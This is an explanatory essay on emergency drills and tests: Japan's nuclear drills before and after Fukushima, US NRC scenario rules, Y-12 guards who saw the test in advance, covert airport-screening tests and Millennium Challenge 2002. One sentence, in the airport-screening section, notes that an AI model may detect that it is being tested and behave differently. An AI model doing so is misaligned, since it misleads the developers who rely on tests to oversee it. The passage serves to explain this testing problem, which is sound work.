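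Niigata eventually held its earthquake drill in November 2014, when Japan was already revising its drills in response to Fukushima. The Japan Times (2014) reported that about 1,500 people took part. In the scenario, an earthquake cut the power at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and left TEPCO unable to cool a reactor. National and prefectural officials were still arguing over when to hand out iodine pills, which protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

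### Had Japan really left out severe accidents?

NAIIC found that the drills left out severe accidents and combinations of disasters, and that they were "performed for cosmetic purposes". The 2008 scenario seems to contradict the finding about severe accidents, because in it Unit 3 lost its normal and emergency cooling and released radioactive material.

The difference lies mostly in what happens next. Engineers call an accident "severe" when it goes beyond what the plant was designed to handle and badly damages the fuel. A reactor that has lost all cooling is heading toward that point, but it can take hours to get there, and a drill can end the accident first. The Prime Minister's Office mentions no melted fuel or breach of the containment, the sealed structure meant to hold in radioactive material, and does not give the size of the release. A small leak is enough to justify a practice declaration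 and a video conference without disrupting the rest of the emergency plan.

*Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the cabinet's Investigation Committee, supports this reading. It concludes that nobody had prepared for possible damage to a containment vessel followed by a large release outside the plant. So the 2008 drill probably covered the start of a severe accident but not its consequences. This inference is based on brief public summaries, and the full script could show that the organisers went further.

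NAIIC's point about combined disasters holds for the scenarios published in 2008 and 2010 but is too sweeping for Japanese drills in general. The 2005 national drill, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, used lessons from the previous year's earthquake, and the 2007 national drill included a fire. One power company added earthquake damage to some of its own drills. Six days after Aso's exercise, Matsue City held a drill in which a power-line fault cut off Unit 2 of the Shimane plant and its emergency diesel generators then failed (Matsue City, 2008). That left the reactor without alternating current, as happened to all the reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The scenario did not include an earthquake or tsunami, but it shows that at least one local government had considered such a blackout.

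### What the drills assumed, and what happened

Prime Minister Kan had practised declaring a nuclear emergency less than five months before he had to do it. In the drill, the minister proposed the declaration and Kan approved it. The real declaration took more than two hours, according to the government inquiry's account in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*. At about 16:45, TEPCO reported that it might no longer be able to get water into two reactors, which by law counted as an emergency. NISA checked the report and got the industry minister's approval at about 17:35, and the minister then went to see Kan.

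Kan asked whether the reactors could explode or melt down, how powerful they were and what the law required. The officials could not answer many of the questions and had not brought copies of the law. The questions were reasonable for a prime minister to ask, but the drill had not required anybody to know the answers. Kan then left for a short meeting with other party leaders. He agreed to the declaration by 18:30, and the government issued it at 19:03. TEPCO later calculated that fuel damage in Unit 1 had started about thirteen minutes before the declaration was issued.

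The officials also missed a step that the government had rehearsed. In the 2006 national drill, the prime minister transferred some of his powers to the head of the local headquarters so that people near the plant could make decisions faster. This worked so well that the government kept it, and eight of the twelve prefectures audited, including Fukushima, copied it in their own drills. On 11 March, NISA officials took the transfer document to the meeting with Kan but failed to ask for approval. The local headquarters repeatedly asked what had happened to it, and its staff eventually acted as if they had the powers, which they never formally received. The Investigation Committee reported that the transfer was in the script of the annual drill. Its success there had therefore depended on everybody knowing that it came next.

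The local headquarters was supposed to work from an off-site centre, a building where national officials, local governments and the power company would share information and plan the evacuation. Fukushima's was about 5 km from the plant. According to the Cabinet Secretariat, its equipment included dedicated lines for video conferences and a satellite link. In its 2010 study, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency thought a nuclear accident might contaminate such facilities but was unlikely to destroy them directly. It added that planners would have to think about replacements if a scenario included a simultaneous natural disaster, which those of 2008 and 2010 did not.

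In 2011 the earthquake damaged communications and made it hard for staff to reach the centre, and rising radiation later forced those who had got there to leave. The designated replacement, in the city of Minamisoma, was full of people dealing with the earthquake. Auditors had already found that the Fukushima centre had no ventilation filters to keep out radioactive dust, and that in July 2008, three months before the national drill at Fukushima Daiichi, the local inspectors' office had no list of who would staff the centre's working groups.

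Planners also counted on SPEEDI, a computer system that used weather, terrain and release data to predict where radioactive material would travel. Staff at the off-site centre were to use its maps to decide which areas to evacuate. At Fukushima, the plant's instruments lost power, so the release data never came. Technicians could still get a rough idea of the direction by running the system with an assumed release, but the government instead based its evacuation orders on circles drawn around the plant. Drills that supplied the release data could not have taught staff what to do without it. Information on local populations and shelters was also often old, and four of the twelve prefectures audited had not updated theirs once in three years.

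Both national scenarios involved a single reactor. At Fukushima Daiichi, staff were trying to cool three at once, and an explosion at one interrupted work on its neighbours. Hydrogen from Unit 3 also flowed through shared ventilation into the Unit 4 building and exploded there, even though Unit 4's reactor had been shut down for inspection. Two months after the accident, Fukui Prefecture (2011), which has more reactors than any other prefecture, reviewed its emergency plan and included accidents at several reactors among the problems that Fukushima had raised.

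Fukui's list also included the length of the emergency and the area of the evacuation. Shimane had planned a seven-hour drill, but fuel damage in Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 2 began more than three days after the earthquake. Japan's emergency planning zones extended 8 to 10 km from a nuclear plant. Within about a day of the earthquake, the government had ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave.

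### What better drills could have changed

Some of the practice helped. At 20:50 on 11 March, Fukushima Prefecture drew on its earlier training and told people within 2 km of the plant to leave, about half an hour before the national government ordered a 3 km evacuation. According to Chijiwa, NAIIC also praised the senior officials in the prime minister's crisis centre for being used to emergencies and quick to coordinate their ministries. Japan has many earthquakes and typhoons, so these officials had real experience as well as drills, and it is hard to say which helped more.

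Even a scripted drill can show residents where the assembly point is and give officials a first look at an evacuation order, but harder drills would probably have improved the government's response. If Kan had been free to ask questions in the October 2010 drill, NISA might have discovered that its officials could not answer them. If the organisers had cut the off-site centre's telephone lines, somebody would have had to decide who took over. A few hours of unscripted work in the prime minister's basement crisis centre would have revealed that mobile phones did not work there, a problem that helped to split the leadership between floors in 2011. A drill in which Kan wanted news straight from TEPCO would have shown that the company planned to report to NISA and had no arrangement for keeping the prime minister informed.

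More realistic drills might have saved lives during the evacuation. Dozens of patients from hospitals and nursing homes died while being moved or soon afterward. National drills had included help for vulnerable people since 2002, but moving volunteers on open roads is different from finding vehicles for bedridden patients after an earthquake. A drill with damaged roads and missing buses could have shown how long evacuating patients would take, and perhaps that some were safer staying until proper transport arrived.

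Better training inside the plant might have helped too, though it is less clear how much. At Unit 3, the subject of the 2008 drill, operators shut down a cooling system before they had another source of water ready, and no water went into the reactor for more than six hours. The tsunami also hit TEPCO's other plant in the area, Fukushima Daini, but staff there made sure that a replacement water source worked before switching to it, which one of them called "the very natural thing to do". The Investigation Committee judged the response at Daiichi inadequate by comparison, but acknowledged that Daini still had outside power and its staff were under less strain. It could not say whether getting water into Units 1 and 3 earlier would have prevented the explosions.

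The commissions attributed the disaster mainly to the plant's design and to the failure to plan for a large tsunami or make anyone do so. No drill would have raised the sea wall or moved the generators. NAIIC called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Required earthquake reinforcements at Units 1 to 3 were unfinished, with NISA's tacit consent. A drill can reveal the danger of flooding, but TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. An exercise with a flooded generator room would have taught them little, though the mayors on Aso's video conference might have learned a good deal from it and could have started asking about the sea wall.

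## Scripts, advance notice and rehearsed answers

Flooding the generator room in the prime minister's drill would have tested much less if everyone had read about the flood beforehand. The organisers of Japan's national drill did hand out the scenario in advance, so officials could look up the law the night before. American nuclear regulators call it preconditioning when participants learn from repeated or leaked scenarios what will happen and what answer is expected. Participants then respond to the exercise they expect instead of the events in front of them.

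### How participants come to know the answer

Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. Most of the clues come from planning decisions that are sensible taken one at a time.

American nuclear plants hold a major exercise every two years, with federal evaluators watching. In *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)*, written for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2016) complains that planners set the date many months ahead, which lets the main responders keep the day free of holidays and meetings. The exercise also takes place on a weekday during working hours, when the plant can easily reach them all. It may show that these people know their jobs, but it doesn't test whether the plant could reach them at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

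Exercises become predictable when they are repeated. Evaluators want to see certain skills each time, so a planner who has found a scenario that tests them all has little reason to write another. After a few rounds, the staff know roughly what will go wrong and how the exercise will end.

A detailed script sets out what people should do as well as what will happen. Organisers of a large drill have a practical reason to write one, since late buses would leave several hundred volunteers waiting in a car park.

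Lochbaum describes how operators at the Millstone plant in Connecticut rehearsed for a test on one of its reactors. Each operator who would touch a switch had a colleague checking every step against the written procedure, and the group practised in a simulator two days before. In the real test, an operator turned a switch the wrong way. The checker missed it, a supervisor who was watching misread it, and the operator turned the switch the wrong way three more times. Reactor power rose by 8% during a test that was not supposed to change it. Some of the people on shift had missed the rehearsal. The rehearsal had also given the checkers no practice at catching mistakes, because the operators had done everything correctly.

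Millstone's managers had lost some of their rehearsed team by the day of the test. In an emergency exercise, the long notice lets a plant use its best-prepared people, so the result is little guide to how their deputies would perform. The exercise is also usually over within a few hours, before a second shift has to take over. Its short length may matter more than holding it during working hours. The Fukushima accident began on a Friday afternoon, when plenty of staff were at work, but it went on for days.

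Lochbaum suggests cheap remedies that would work even if the exercise date were published. Evaluators could remove one or two of the main responders and see how their deputies manage. They could hold some people at the door to imitate the staggered arrivals of a night-time emergency, or order a shift change three or four hours in, which would also give more people practice.

### Mihama, where the terrorists were "assumed"

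In November 2005, Japan rehearsed its response to a terrorist attack on the Mihama nuclear plant, on the Sea of Japan coast. The Japan Times (2015) called it the first on-site drill of that size to bring together local and central government officials and members of the public, some of whom played victims. American diplomats had mixed feelings about it. *U.S. Criticized Tokyo's Nuclear Plan* (Koh, 2011), a Wall Street Journal report on embassy cables released by WikiLeaks, put the number of participants at nearly 2,000 and reported the diplomats' complaint that careful scripting made such drills less realistic.

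*Japan Conducts Nuclear Terrorism Drill at Plant on Sea of Japan Coast*, a 2006 cable from the U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, gives the drill's timetable. In the scenario, terrorists attacked the plant with mortars at seven in the morning and damaged a reactor. The siren that was meant to warn residents an hour later was only assumed, and the embassy's observer in a nearby city heard nothing. Boats, helicopters and buses evacuated 70 volunteers. The coast guard captured three terrorists at sea, although the official scenario marked most of the terrorists' activities as "assumed". By about four o'clock the drill had ended and the organisers were holding a press conference.

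The script listed officials' actions in fine detail and contained no surprises. The embassy found the drill "a bit too scripted and perfect", according to *Japan's Nuclear Sites Raised U.S. Concerns* (2011), and several Japanese nuclear emergency officials also thought it a bit unrealistic. One participating official told the embassy that the detail was necessary because so many organisations were working together for the first time, and that getting them to communicate so smoothly was an accomplishment in itself.

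That is a good defence of Mihama as practice. A police force and a power company that have never spoken to each other need a way to begin working together, and a surprise on the first day might have taught them only that they were confused. But the organisers also wanted to verify the participants' capabilities. Because the script supplied the decisions, the exercise could not show whether officials would have made them unaided.

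The drill left the plant's defences largely unexamined. According to The Japan Times' *Secrets bill raises fears among nuclear foes* (2013), much of it was about evacuating residents, while the American observers worried more about gaps in security. Koh recounts that some months earlier, an American official visiting Mihama had seen police officers asleep in their vehicle. The drill could not have revealed this problem because its terrorists were only assumed. The newspaper Yomiuri noted that the evacuation, held in late November, also did not have to deal with the crowds who swim near the plant in summer.

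Ten months later, Ibaraki Prefecture held a similar drill around the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant, with more than 2,000 people. Participants had copies of the scenario in advance, and U.S. Embassy Tokyo's *Civil Protection Drill in Ibaraki Prefecture* (2006) describes a member of a prefectural task force reading it during the drill. Residents knew when they would leave and how long the journey would take. By noon they had all arrived and the authorities had captured all the terrorists. The simulated release of radioactivity began at 12:10 and had stopped by 13:10, before the press conference at 14:00.

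At that press conference Genzo Inoue, an official from the Cabinet Secretariat, said the organisers should not have issued the scenario in advance. The governor, Masaru Hashimoto, agreed, but said citizens had gained from practising their roles. The elderly residents and schoolchildren who made the journey learned the way to the shelter even with the timetable in hand, but the task force needed to practise deciding when to send them.

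### The accident that always ended in a release

Emergency exercises at American nuclear plants became predictable even though no one disclosed the scenarios in advance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, explained why in *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), its notice of a new rule. Plants had been through many evaluated exercises and knew what the NRC and FEMA expected to see. They worked with state and local agencies to design scenarios that would show every important skill in a form that was easy to evaluate.

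In almost all the scenarios, the emergency rose step by step through the four official classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", and the plant's staff could not stop the accident before radioactive material escaped. The release began after a general emergency was declared and ended before the exercise did. The NRC considered the timing improbable and the typical mode of containment failure unlikely.

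The scenario for a May 2012 drill at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa began with a truck developing mechanical trouble and running into the plant, and ended with a radioactive release. *Nuclear emergency planning overhaul draws fire* (DeWitte, 2012) reports an NRC spokeswoman as saying that the release scenarios had become "rote" and that everybody knew how they would end.

Predictable scenarios make an exercise a poor test and can teach the wrong lessons. Suppose a plant's emergency team has to decide whether to recommend an evacuation. If every scenario ends in a large release, a team that always recommends evacuation will always be right, and the evaluators can't tell whether it read the instruments or remembered the last exercise. In a real accident the operators might stop the leak, and a needless evacuation can kill people, as the deaths of hospital patients moved during the Fukushima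 evacuation suggest. A crew may also learn that trying to fix the reactor is futile, because it never works in exercises. In 2006 the commissioners who head the NRC called such lessons "negative training" when they told their staff to work on less predictable scenarios.

The NRC's notice also contains some evidence that good exercise results overstated what plants could do. Plants are expected to declare an emergency within about 15 minutes of seeing the signs of one, and their reported performance at this in drills was consistently high. Yet between 2000 and 2009 the NRC identified 13 real events in which a plant made the declaration late or not at all. All 13 were in the two lowest emergency classes, and the notice doesn't give the number of declarations made on time, so we can't calculate a failure rate to compare with the drill scores. A small real fault may also be harder to recognise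 than a large staged one, but that is itself a difference between drills and the job, since staff in a drill know that an emergency is coming and only have to work out which kind.

### What the 2011 rule requires

Before 2011 the NRC could not directly require particular events in a scenario. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it wanted plants to practise for an armed assault, in which staff might have to shelter from gunfire, work around fires and locked doors, and do without their usual emergency centre. Every power plant said it would add such drills, and the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, wrote guidance for them. The NRC decided this was not enough, because it could not make plants keep up a voluntary programme.

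The rule that followed tells plants to use scenarios that give reasonable assurance that participants will not respond out of anticipation. Over each eight-year cycle, a plant has to vary its exercises so that staff face:

- an attack on the site;
- an accident with no release, or one too small to require action by the public;
- an emergency that starts in one of the two highest classes or escalates rapidly to it;
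- the loss of a large part of the plant to explosion or fire;
- the need to combine outside help with the plant's own response.

One exercise can include several of these. Plants must keep a record of which ones they have used and send the NRC each scenario at least 60 days before the exercise, so that the agency can check for repetition.

The details were contentious. The NRC received 687 separate comments on the proposed rule and related guidance. At meetings that FEMA held on its own exercise policy, participants debated who should review scenarios, whether an exercise could skip one of the emergency classes, and how far the size of the release could vary. The size of the release matters to local agencies because, if there is none, the staff who check evacuees for contamination may miss a day's normal work without getting to practise their role.

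Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists, both critics of the nuclear industry, objected instead that the rule was too weak. It came out in the year of the Fukushima accident, and an exercise in which no radiation escapes does sound like the Japanese "safety myth" that a severe accident could not happen. Such an exercise is probably easier on its own. But including some of them improves all the others, because staff can no longer assume a release and have to work out during each exercise whether to expect one.

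The critics had a stronger point about natural disasters. John Rachow, a physician in Iowa who had studied Fukushima, told DeWitte that floods and tornadoes could hinder an evacuation and cut off the outside power that a plant needs for cooling. In 2012 the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, petitioned the NRC to require exercises that included the natural disasters likely in each region. The NRC rejected the petition two years later. The two sides disagreed about how many drills already featured a natural disaster, but a count would not settle much, because a drill can start with a storm that causes the imaginary accident but leaves every road open and every telephone working.

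Staff can still anticipate some scenarios under the rule, because its list of required events is public and a plant holds only about four of these exercises in eight years. If six years have passed without a simulated attack on the site, they can guess what is coming next. The scenario requirements also don't address most of what Lochbaum was still complaining about in 2016, including the published date, the working hours and the early finish.

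The scenario list may soon apply to fewer plants. In July, following a 2025 presidential order to overhaul its regulations, the NRC (2026) proposed opening "performance-based" emergency planning to every type of reactor. Under this approach, the regulator specifies what a plant must be able to do and leaves more of the method to the plant. Small and novel reactors have had a version of it since 2023 as an alternative to the detailed regulations that contain the scenario list, so a large plant that switched might no longer have to follow the list. This is an inference from the existing option, because neither the NRC's announcement nor the summary in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) mentions exercise scenarios. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) doesn't list exercises among the main changes in a second proposal, from September.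 The inspection procedure for biennial exercises that the NRC (2026) issued on 1 July still covers exercises based on an attack.

### Guards who saw the test in advance

In June 2003, guards at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for weapons, defeated all four mock attacks in a security test. Computer simulations had predicted that they would lose at least two, so the result made the site's federal manager suspicious. The Energy Department's inspector general investigated and reported in January 2004 that two members of the guard force had improperly been allowed to see the simulations of all four attacks shortly before the test. The test was supposed to supply realistic data for the site's security plan, but the inspector general considered the results tainted and unreliable.

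Current and former guards told the investigators that such things had gone on at the department's Oak Ridge sites since the mid-1980s. They said guards had learned which building and wall the attackers would target, and had parked trucks where they would provide cover. Managers had replaced weaker guards with their best people. Some guards had removed the batteries from the sensors that registered a laser "hit", or covered the sensors with tape or mud, so that they could not be counted as killed. These accounts are weaker evidence than the findings about June 2003, because they come from interviews about events up to two decades old. But any organisation that knows the date of an exercise long in advance can gain a similar advantage less deliberately, by having its best people on duty that day.

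In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12 before dawn and reached the outside wall of the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and waited for the guards. The inspector general blamed unrepaired cameras, a slow response to alarms, and poor communication. False alarms were common, and guards who heard the intruders hammering on the wall took the noise for maintenance work.

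No evidence connects the intrusion to the spoiled test in 2003, and an honest test might well have missed the weakness that mattered in 2012. Guards in a mock battle know that the alarm signals a simulated attack, while the guards on duty in 2012 had to take seriously an alarm that was usually false. A few weeks after the intrusion, a federal inspector at Y-12 found a copy of a forthcoming written test of the guards' security knowledge, along with the answers, in one of their patrol vehicles.

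### What scripted exercises improve

Most people who run scripted exercises are trying to teach, and there is some reason to think they succeed. Even Lochbaum says that the biennial nuclear exercises have "considerable value" for checking that many separate measures work together and for making people familiar with their jobs. Michael Goldberg, who ran emergency management for the county around Cedar Rapids, told DeWitte that the Duane Arnold drills had helped in the flood of June 2008. Much the same group of responders had been through the drills many times, and they felt readier and more comfortable in their roles. Nobody in the county died in the flood. The drills had rehearsed a radiation leak, so they probably helped by teaching general things, such as who sits where and whom to call.

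Goldberg was judging a programme he helped to run, and he could not compare the outcome in Cedar Rapids with what would have happened without drills. Research on exercises has the same difficulty. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health emergency exercises in 2017 and found that participants commonly knew more about plans and procedures afterwards and felt more confident in their ability to respond, and that exercises exposed gaps in plans. But most of the studies relied on participants' reports about themselves, often collected straight after the exercise, and few had a comparison group or followed people into a real emergency. Hsu and colleagues reviewed disaster training for hospital staff in 2004 and also found that drills helped staff learn procedures and exposed problems, but they judged the studies too weak for firm conclusions.

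Real emergencies occasionally provide a better comparison. After the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017, Skryabina and colleagues questioned health workers who had responded to it. Those who had already taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who had not. This is more persuasive than a questionnaire handed out at the end of a drill, because these workers had since experienced a real emergency. Even so, it measures only how prepared they felt. Keener or more senior staff may also be more likely both to attend exercises and to feel prepared.

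It is hard to judge an exercise by how confident participants feel afterward, because an empty exercise also produces confidence. To find out whether the training worked, researchers would need to test trained and untrained staff on a scenario that neither group had seen.

None of this research shows that a script teaches better than an open scenario. The case for scripts rests more on the common-sense view that beginners learn a procedure faster if they can first go through it slowly, in order, with someone telling them what comes next. That case is strongest for a first joint drill like Mihama's and weakens with each repetition. Ibaraki had held regular nuclear disaster drills since the Tokaimura accident of 1999. The terrorist scenario was new in 2006, but officials had had several years to learn the rest, and at least one of them was still following a written script.

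## Unannounced and free-play exercises

The obvious remedy for a drill like Ibaraki's is to stop giving participants the scenario in advance. In an unannounced exercise, organisers hide the time, the scenario or both from the people they are testing. In free play, they also let participants' choices, including the adversary's, decide the outcome. Both formats make it harder for an unprepared organisation to pass, but they can also hurt people, because some of those involved do not know what is going on.

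### What organisers can hide

If the hospital runs another network-outage exercise and hides only the date, the nurses can still reread the procedure, but the ward sister cannot put her best people on duty or stack fresh charts by the door. If the hospital instead announces the date and hides the scenario, as Japan's nuclear operators mostly do, everyone is present and alert, and the exercise tests whether they can work out what has gone wrong.

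The hospital could also hide that there is a test. Then the staff have to notice the problem and believe it, as the guards at Y-12 failed to do in 2012. Covert tests of airport screeners and simulated attacks on banks work this way. An undisclosed test is the most realistic kind of surprise and the most dangerous, because people will respond as they would to a real emergency.

Finally, organisers can leave the adversary's moves open. A red-team member who phones a clerk while posing as the IT department can change the story if the clerk gets suspicious, so even the organisers don't know what will happen next. Keeping the date secret is a separate choice, since a war game scheduled a year ahead can still be free play and a surprise evacuation can follow a rigid script. Readers therefore learn little from the word "unannounced" in a report unless it also explains what the participants didn't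 know.

### Who still has to know

Even an unannounced exercise needs people who know about it, usually a small control group. Its members know the whole plan, can tell a test event from a real one, and can stop the exercise at any moment. They must be reachable throughout, and at least one must have authority over everyone who might respond.

In September 2019, two employees of the security firm Coalfire broke into a county courthouse in Iowa at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test its security, and they carried a letter saying so. But the control group, the officials who knew about the test, worked for the state, and nobody had told the county, which owned the building. The sheriff had the two men arrested for burglary, and prosecutors took months to drop the charges.

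Participants also need an unmistakable signal that distinguishes the exercise from a real event. Hawaii's emergency agency failed to give one on 13 January 2018. According to the Federal Communications Commission's investigation, a night-shift supervisor started an unannounced missile-warning drill just as the day shift was taking over. The supervisor played a recorded message that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained the words "this is not a drill". The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, so nobody was overseeing the incoming one. A warning officer who had heard only the second phrase sent a real alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. British and Canadian soldiers reserve the phrase "no duff" for reporting a real casualty during an exercise, so that it isn't mistaken for a simulated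 one.

Where weapons are involved, safety limits how much surprise is possible. The NRC stages mock assaults on American nuclear plants and tells each plant weeks ahead. The plant needs the time to arrange two sets of guards, one to fight the mock attackers using laser equipment and another to keep protecting the site with real ammunition. The guards in the exercise know that an attack is coming but not how it will unfold.

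The hospital would need limits of its own. It could tell one ward to behave as if the network were down while leaving it running, exempt intensive care, and have a senior nurse ready to restore the electronic records if a patient's treatment was at risk.

### Japan's graded blind drills

The Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced Japan's discredited nuclear regulator in 2012. It has held annual sessions to evaluate power companies' emergency drills since fiscal 2013, according to the Cabinet Office's *2025 Disaster Management White Paper*. Its staff take part in the drills from its emergency centre in Tokyo, where they have to find out from the company what is happening to the reactor, and they then help grade the company.

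For drills held in the fiscal year to March 2018, the regulator gave an A, B or C on nine points:

- sharing information with the regulator;
- sending the notifications the law requires;
- operating communications equipment;
- using the system that displays plant data;
- the difficulty of the scenario;
- the variety of scenarios;
- public relations;
- support from outside the plant;
- visits by observers to each other's drills.

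Grading the scenario was sensible because a company could no longer get top marks by setting itself an easy problem. By fiscal 2020 the evaluation had 11 points, and staff at the regulator's end of the video link scored information sharing from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (2021) gave an A for an average of 3 or more, a B for at least 2 and a C for anything lower. Under its criteria for tools such as shared status sheets, an A meant using them to help exchange information, a B meant exchanging information without particular trouble, and a C meant having trouble that called for improvement.

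TEPCO (2018) lists five As, three Bs and a C for the drill held at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in March 2018. The C, the lowest possible rating, was for information sharing, which the regulator considered the most important of the nine points. One of the regulator's commissioners called it "unforgivable" that the company responsible for the Fukushima disaster should do so badly. The Japan Times reported that July that the plant had received the lowest possible rating, but this was true only of information sharing.

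TEPCO's explanation shows that a harder exercise can uncover communication problems. Only one employee at headquarters was listening to the plant's announcements and misheard some of them, and headquarters concluded before the plant did that the fuel was damaged. The person briefing the regulator talked too fast and left out important readings. Another problem came from TEPCO's response to the 2011 Fukushima accident, when questions and orders that headquarters passed on had confused people at the plant. The company had since trained headquarters staff to leave the plant alone, so they hesitated to call it even when the regulator needed an answer.

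TEPCO picked a team of experienced people and had them practise repeatedly from August until the next graded drill in October 2018. In some sessions they could stop and check what they were doing. Three people now listened to the plant instead of one. According to TEPCO's follow-up report, headquarters held 22 practice exercises that fiscal year and the plant held 13, including joint ones. The team got an A for information sharing in the October drill. The grade is good evidence that the practice worked for that team, but weaker evidence of how well whoever was on duty in a real accident would do. TEPCO recognised this and had the team train and assess other staff.

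In November 2018, a month after the successful drill, a cable caught fire at the plant. Sasaki Hiroshi, who was vice-chairman of Niigata Prefecture's committee on nuclear evacuation, says TEPCO could not find the fire and was slow to inform the fire brigade and local government. In *Fundamental Problems of TEPCO's Evacuation Plan Revealed by Niigata Prefectural Committee*, he objects that evacuation drills around the plant assume TEPCO will report an accident promptly and correctly. The graded drill had tested communication from headquarters to the regulator, so the A was not necessarily wrong, but it did not cover the people who had to call the fire brigade.

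Information sharing at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa slipped to a B in each of the next two years, although the criteria changed, so the grades aren't strictly comparable. TEPCO (2021) gives an unusually full account of the second of these drills, on 12 March 2021. None of the players had seen the scenario, and controllers fed them information as they went. In the scenario, an earthquake knocked out cooling at Unit 7 while water drained from the spent-fuel pool at Unit 6, and Unit 7's fuel was damaged within about two hours. TEPCO had filled the senior posts at the plant with people who had missed the previous two graded drills, but they still sent every emergency notification within 15 minutes. Headquarters was again the weak point, failing to keep the regulator up to date when events moved quickly. The regulator's staff rated it between 2.3 and 2.4 out of 5, and TEPCO ran another drill in June.

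Even this exercise kept only the scenario secret from the players. It took place on a weekday during working hours. At noon the players took a two-hour break, and the simulated accident moved forward 23 and a half hours, so nobody had to manage it overnight or hand over to another shift.

In August 2021 the regulator asked the power companies whether drills so focused on sharing information did enough to improve, or even measure, their ability to bring an accident under control. The companies replied that keeping officials informed was important in a disaster and that the drills should continue. A growing number of plants were getting straight As, and ideas for making the drills harder included naming the participants at the last minute and withholding more information from them. The regulator also planned to have its own inspectors choose equipment faults during drills from fiscal 2024,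 so that companies would not set all their own problems.

Japan's companies practise something close to free play in separate exercises on reactor simulators. The commanders' decisions determine how the accident develops, and the organisers call the format "multi-ending". A crew that makes a bad choice has to deal with the consequences, which could not happen in the prime minister's drill of 2008. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa held two of these exercises in 2020 and another in June 2021. Field crews also do timed drills. In one in early 2024, they vented a reactor containment in 36 minutes, within the 40 allowed, and days later they responded to an imaginary aircraft crash that TEPCO had not told them about.

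In January 2026, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's Unit 6 became the first TEPCO reactor to restart since the Fukushima accident. The plant held its graded drill that March and received an A on every item except accuracy, which got a B because headquarters' report to an emergency meeting with the regulator contained mistakes. TEPCO (2026) said the plant had by then held 200 emergency drills since the accident.

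That is much better than the C of 2018. So much practice has made the staff better at the drill, and probably at the job too. TEPCO summarises the 2025 and 2026 scenarios in the same words: an earthquake, several equipment failures and a fire, followed by the loss of water to the reactor. The details may have differed a good deal, but staff who hadn't seen the 2026 scenario could have guessed its outline, which is a mild form of preconditioning.

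### Covert tests of airport screeners

The best-known result of any covert test is probably the one that ABC News reported on 1 June 2015. Undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had tried to take mock explosives and banned weapons through airport checkpoints, and screeners had missed them in 67 of 70 attempts. The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, lost that job the same day.

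The figure came from officials who had been briefed on a classified report, and the government has never published it. The department's inspector general, John Roth, confirmed the general picture to Congress that November, calling the results "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across eight airports. He said the testers were ordinary auditors with no special training, which makes the result worse than it seemed when news reports described them as elite "red teams". If the leaked figure is right, the screeners caught about 4% of the items. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is only 12%, so chance alone could not explain such a poor result. But the testers chose what to carry and how to hide it, so the figure does not estimate what share of the weapons passengers actually bring would get through.

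The inspector general's office tested 20 airports in 2017 and again found failures by screeners and in their equipment and procedures. It made eight recommendations and testified to Congress that the TSA had completed one of them by June 2019.

In *Aviation Security* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined what the TSA did with the results of its own covert tests. The TSA had set up a process in 2015 for fixing system-wide weaknesses. As of September 2018, it had not formally resolved any of the nine weaknesses its inspectors had submitted, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months just to decide which office should begin. Some practical improvements may have gone ahead outside the formal process, but the process was not a reliable way to produce them. The TSA has since adopted deadlines, and GAO has closed all its recommendations.

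GAO also questioned how covert the tests were. Headquarters ran some of them, and TSA officials at the airports ran others. In the airport-run tests, a screener might well recognise a tester or hear about the test from a colleague. The TSA reviewed its results and decided they were too unreliable to show how screeners were doing nationally. In March 2020 it started again with specially trained teams, standard test items and a planned sample of airports.

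AI developers have a related problem, because the model they are testing may detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves differently, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military held a war game called Millennium Challenge, which cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people. It combined computer simulation with real troops to test new ways of fighting. The blue force represented the United States, and the red force, commanded by retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. General William Kernan, whose command organised the exercise, told reporters beforehand that it was free play and that the red side could win.

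Blue sent Van Riper an ultimatum. He assumed that an attack would follow and struck first. Blue had expected to listen in on red's communications, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier. Red then attacked the fleet with a mass of cruise missiles and swarms of small boats, some on suicide missions. Within minutes it had sunk an aircraft carrier and most of the ships around it. Accounts of the total range from 16 to 19 ships.

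The controllers restored the ships, continued the exercise, and began to restrict what red could do. According to Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), they ordered red to leave air defences where blue could destroy them and forbade it to shoot at aircraft bringing in blue's troops. Van Riper found that his subordinates were getting instructions that contradicted his. He gave up command about six days into the game, and his complaint that the outcome had been rigged soon reached the press.

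The organisers had a reasonable case for bringing back the fleet. They had real paratroopers, marines and ships for a limited time, and thousands of troops would have had nothing to do if the war had ended in its first days. General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that it made more sense to revive the losers and get another 13 days of experiments out of them. The exercise was also meant to test command systems and planning methods, and those tests did not depend on who won. The organisers also said that peacetime shipping rules had put the simulated fleet unrealistically close to the shore, in which case the sinking was partly a product of the simulation.

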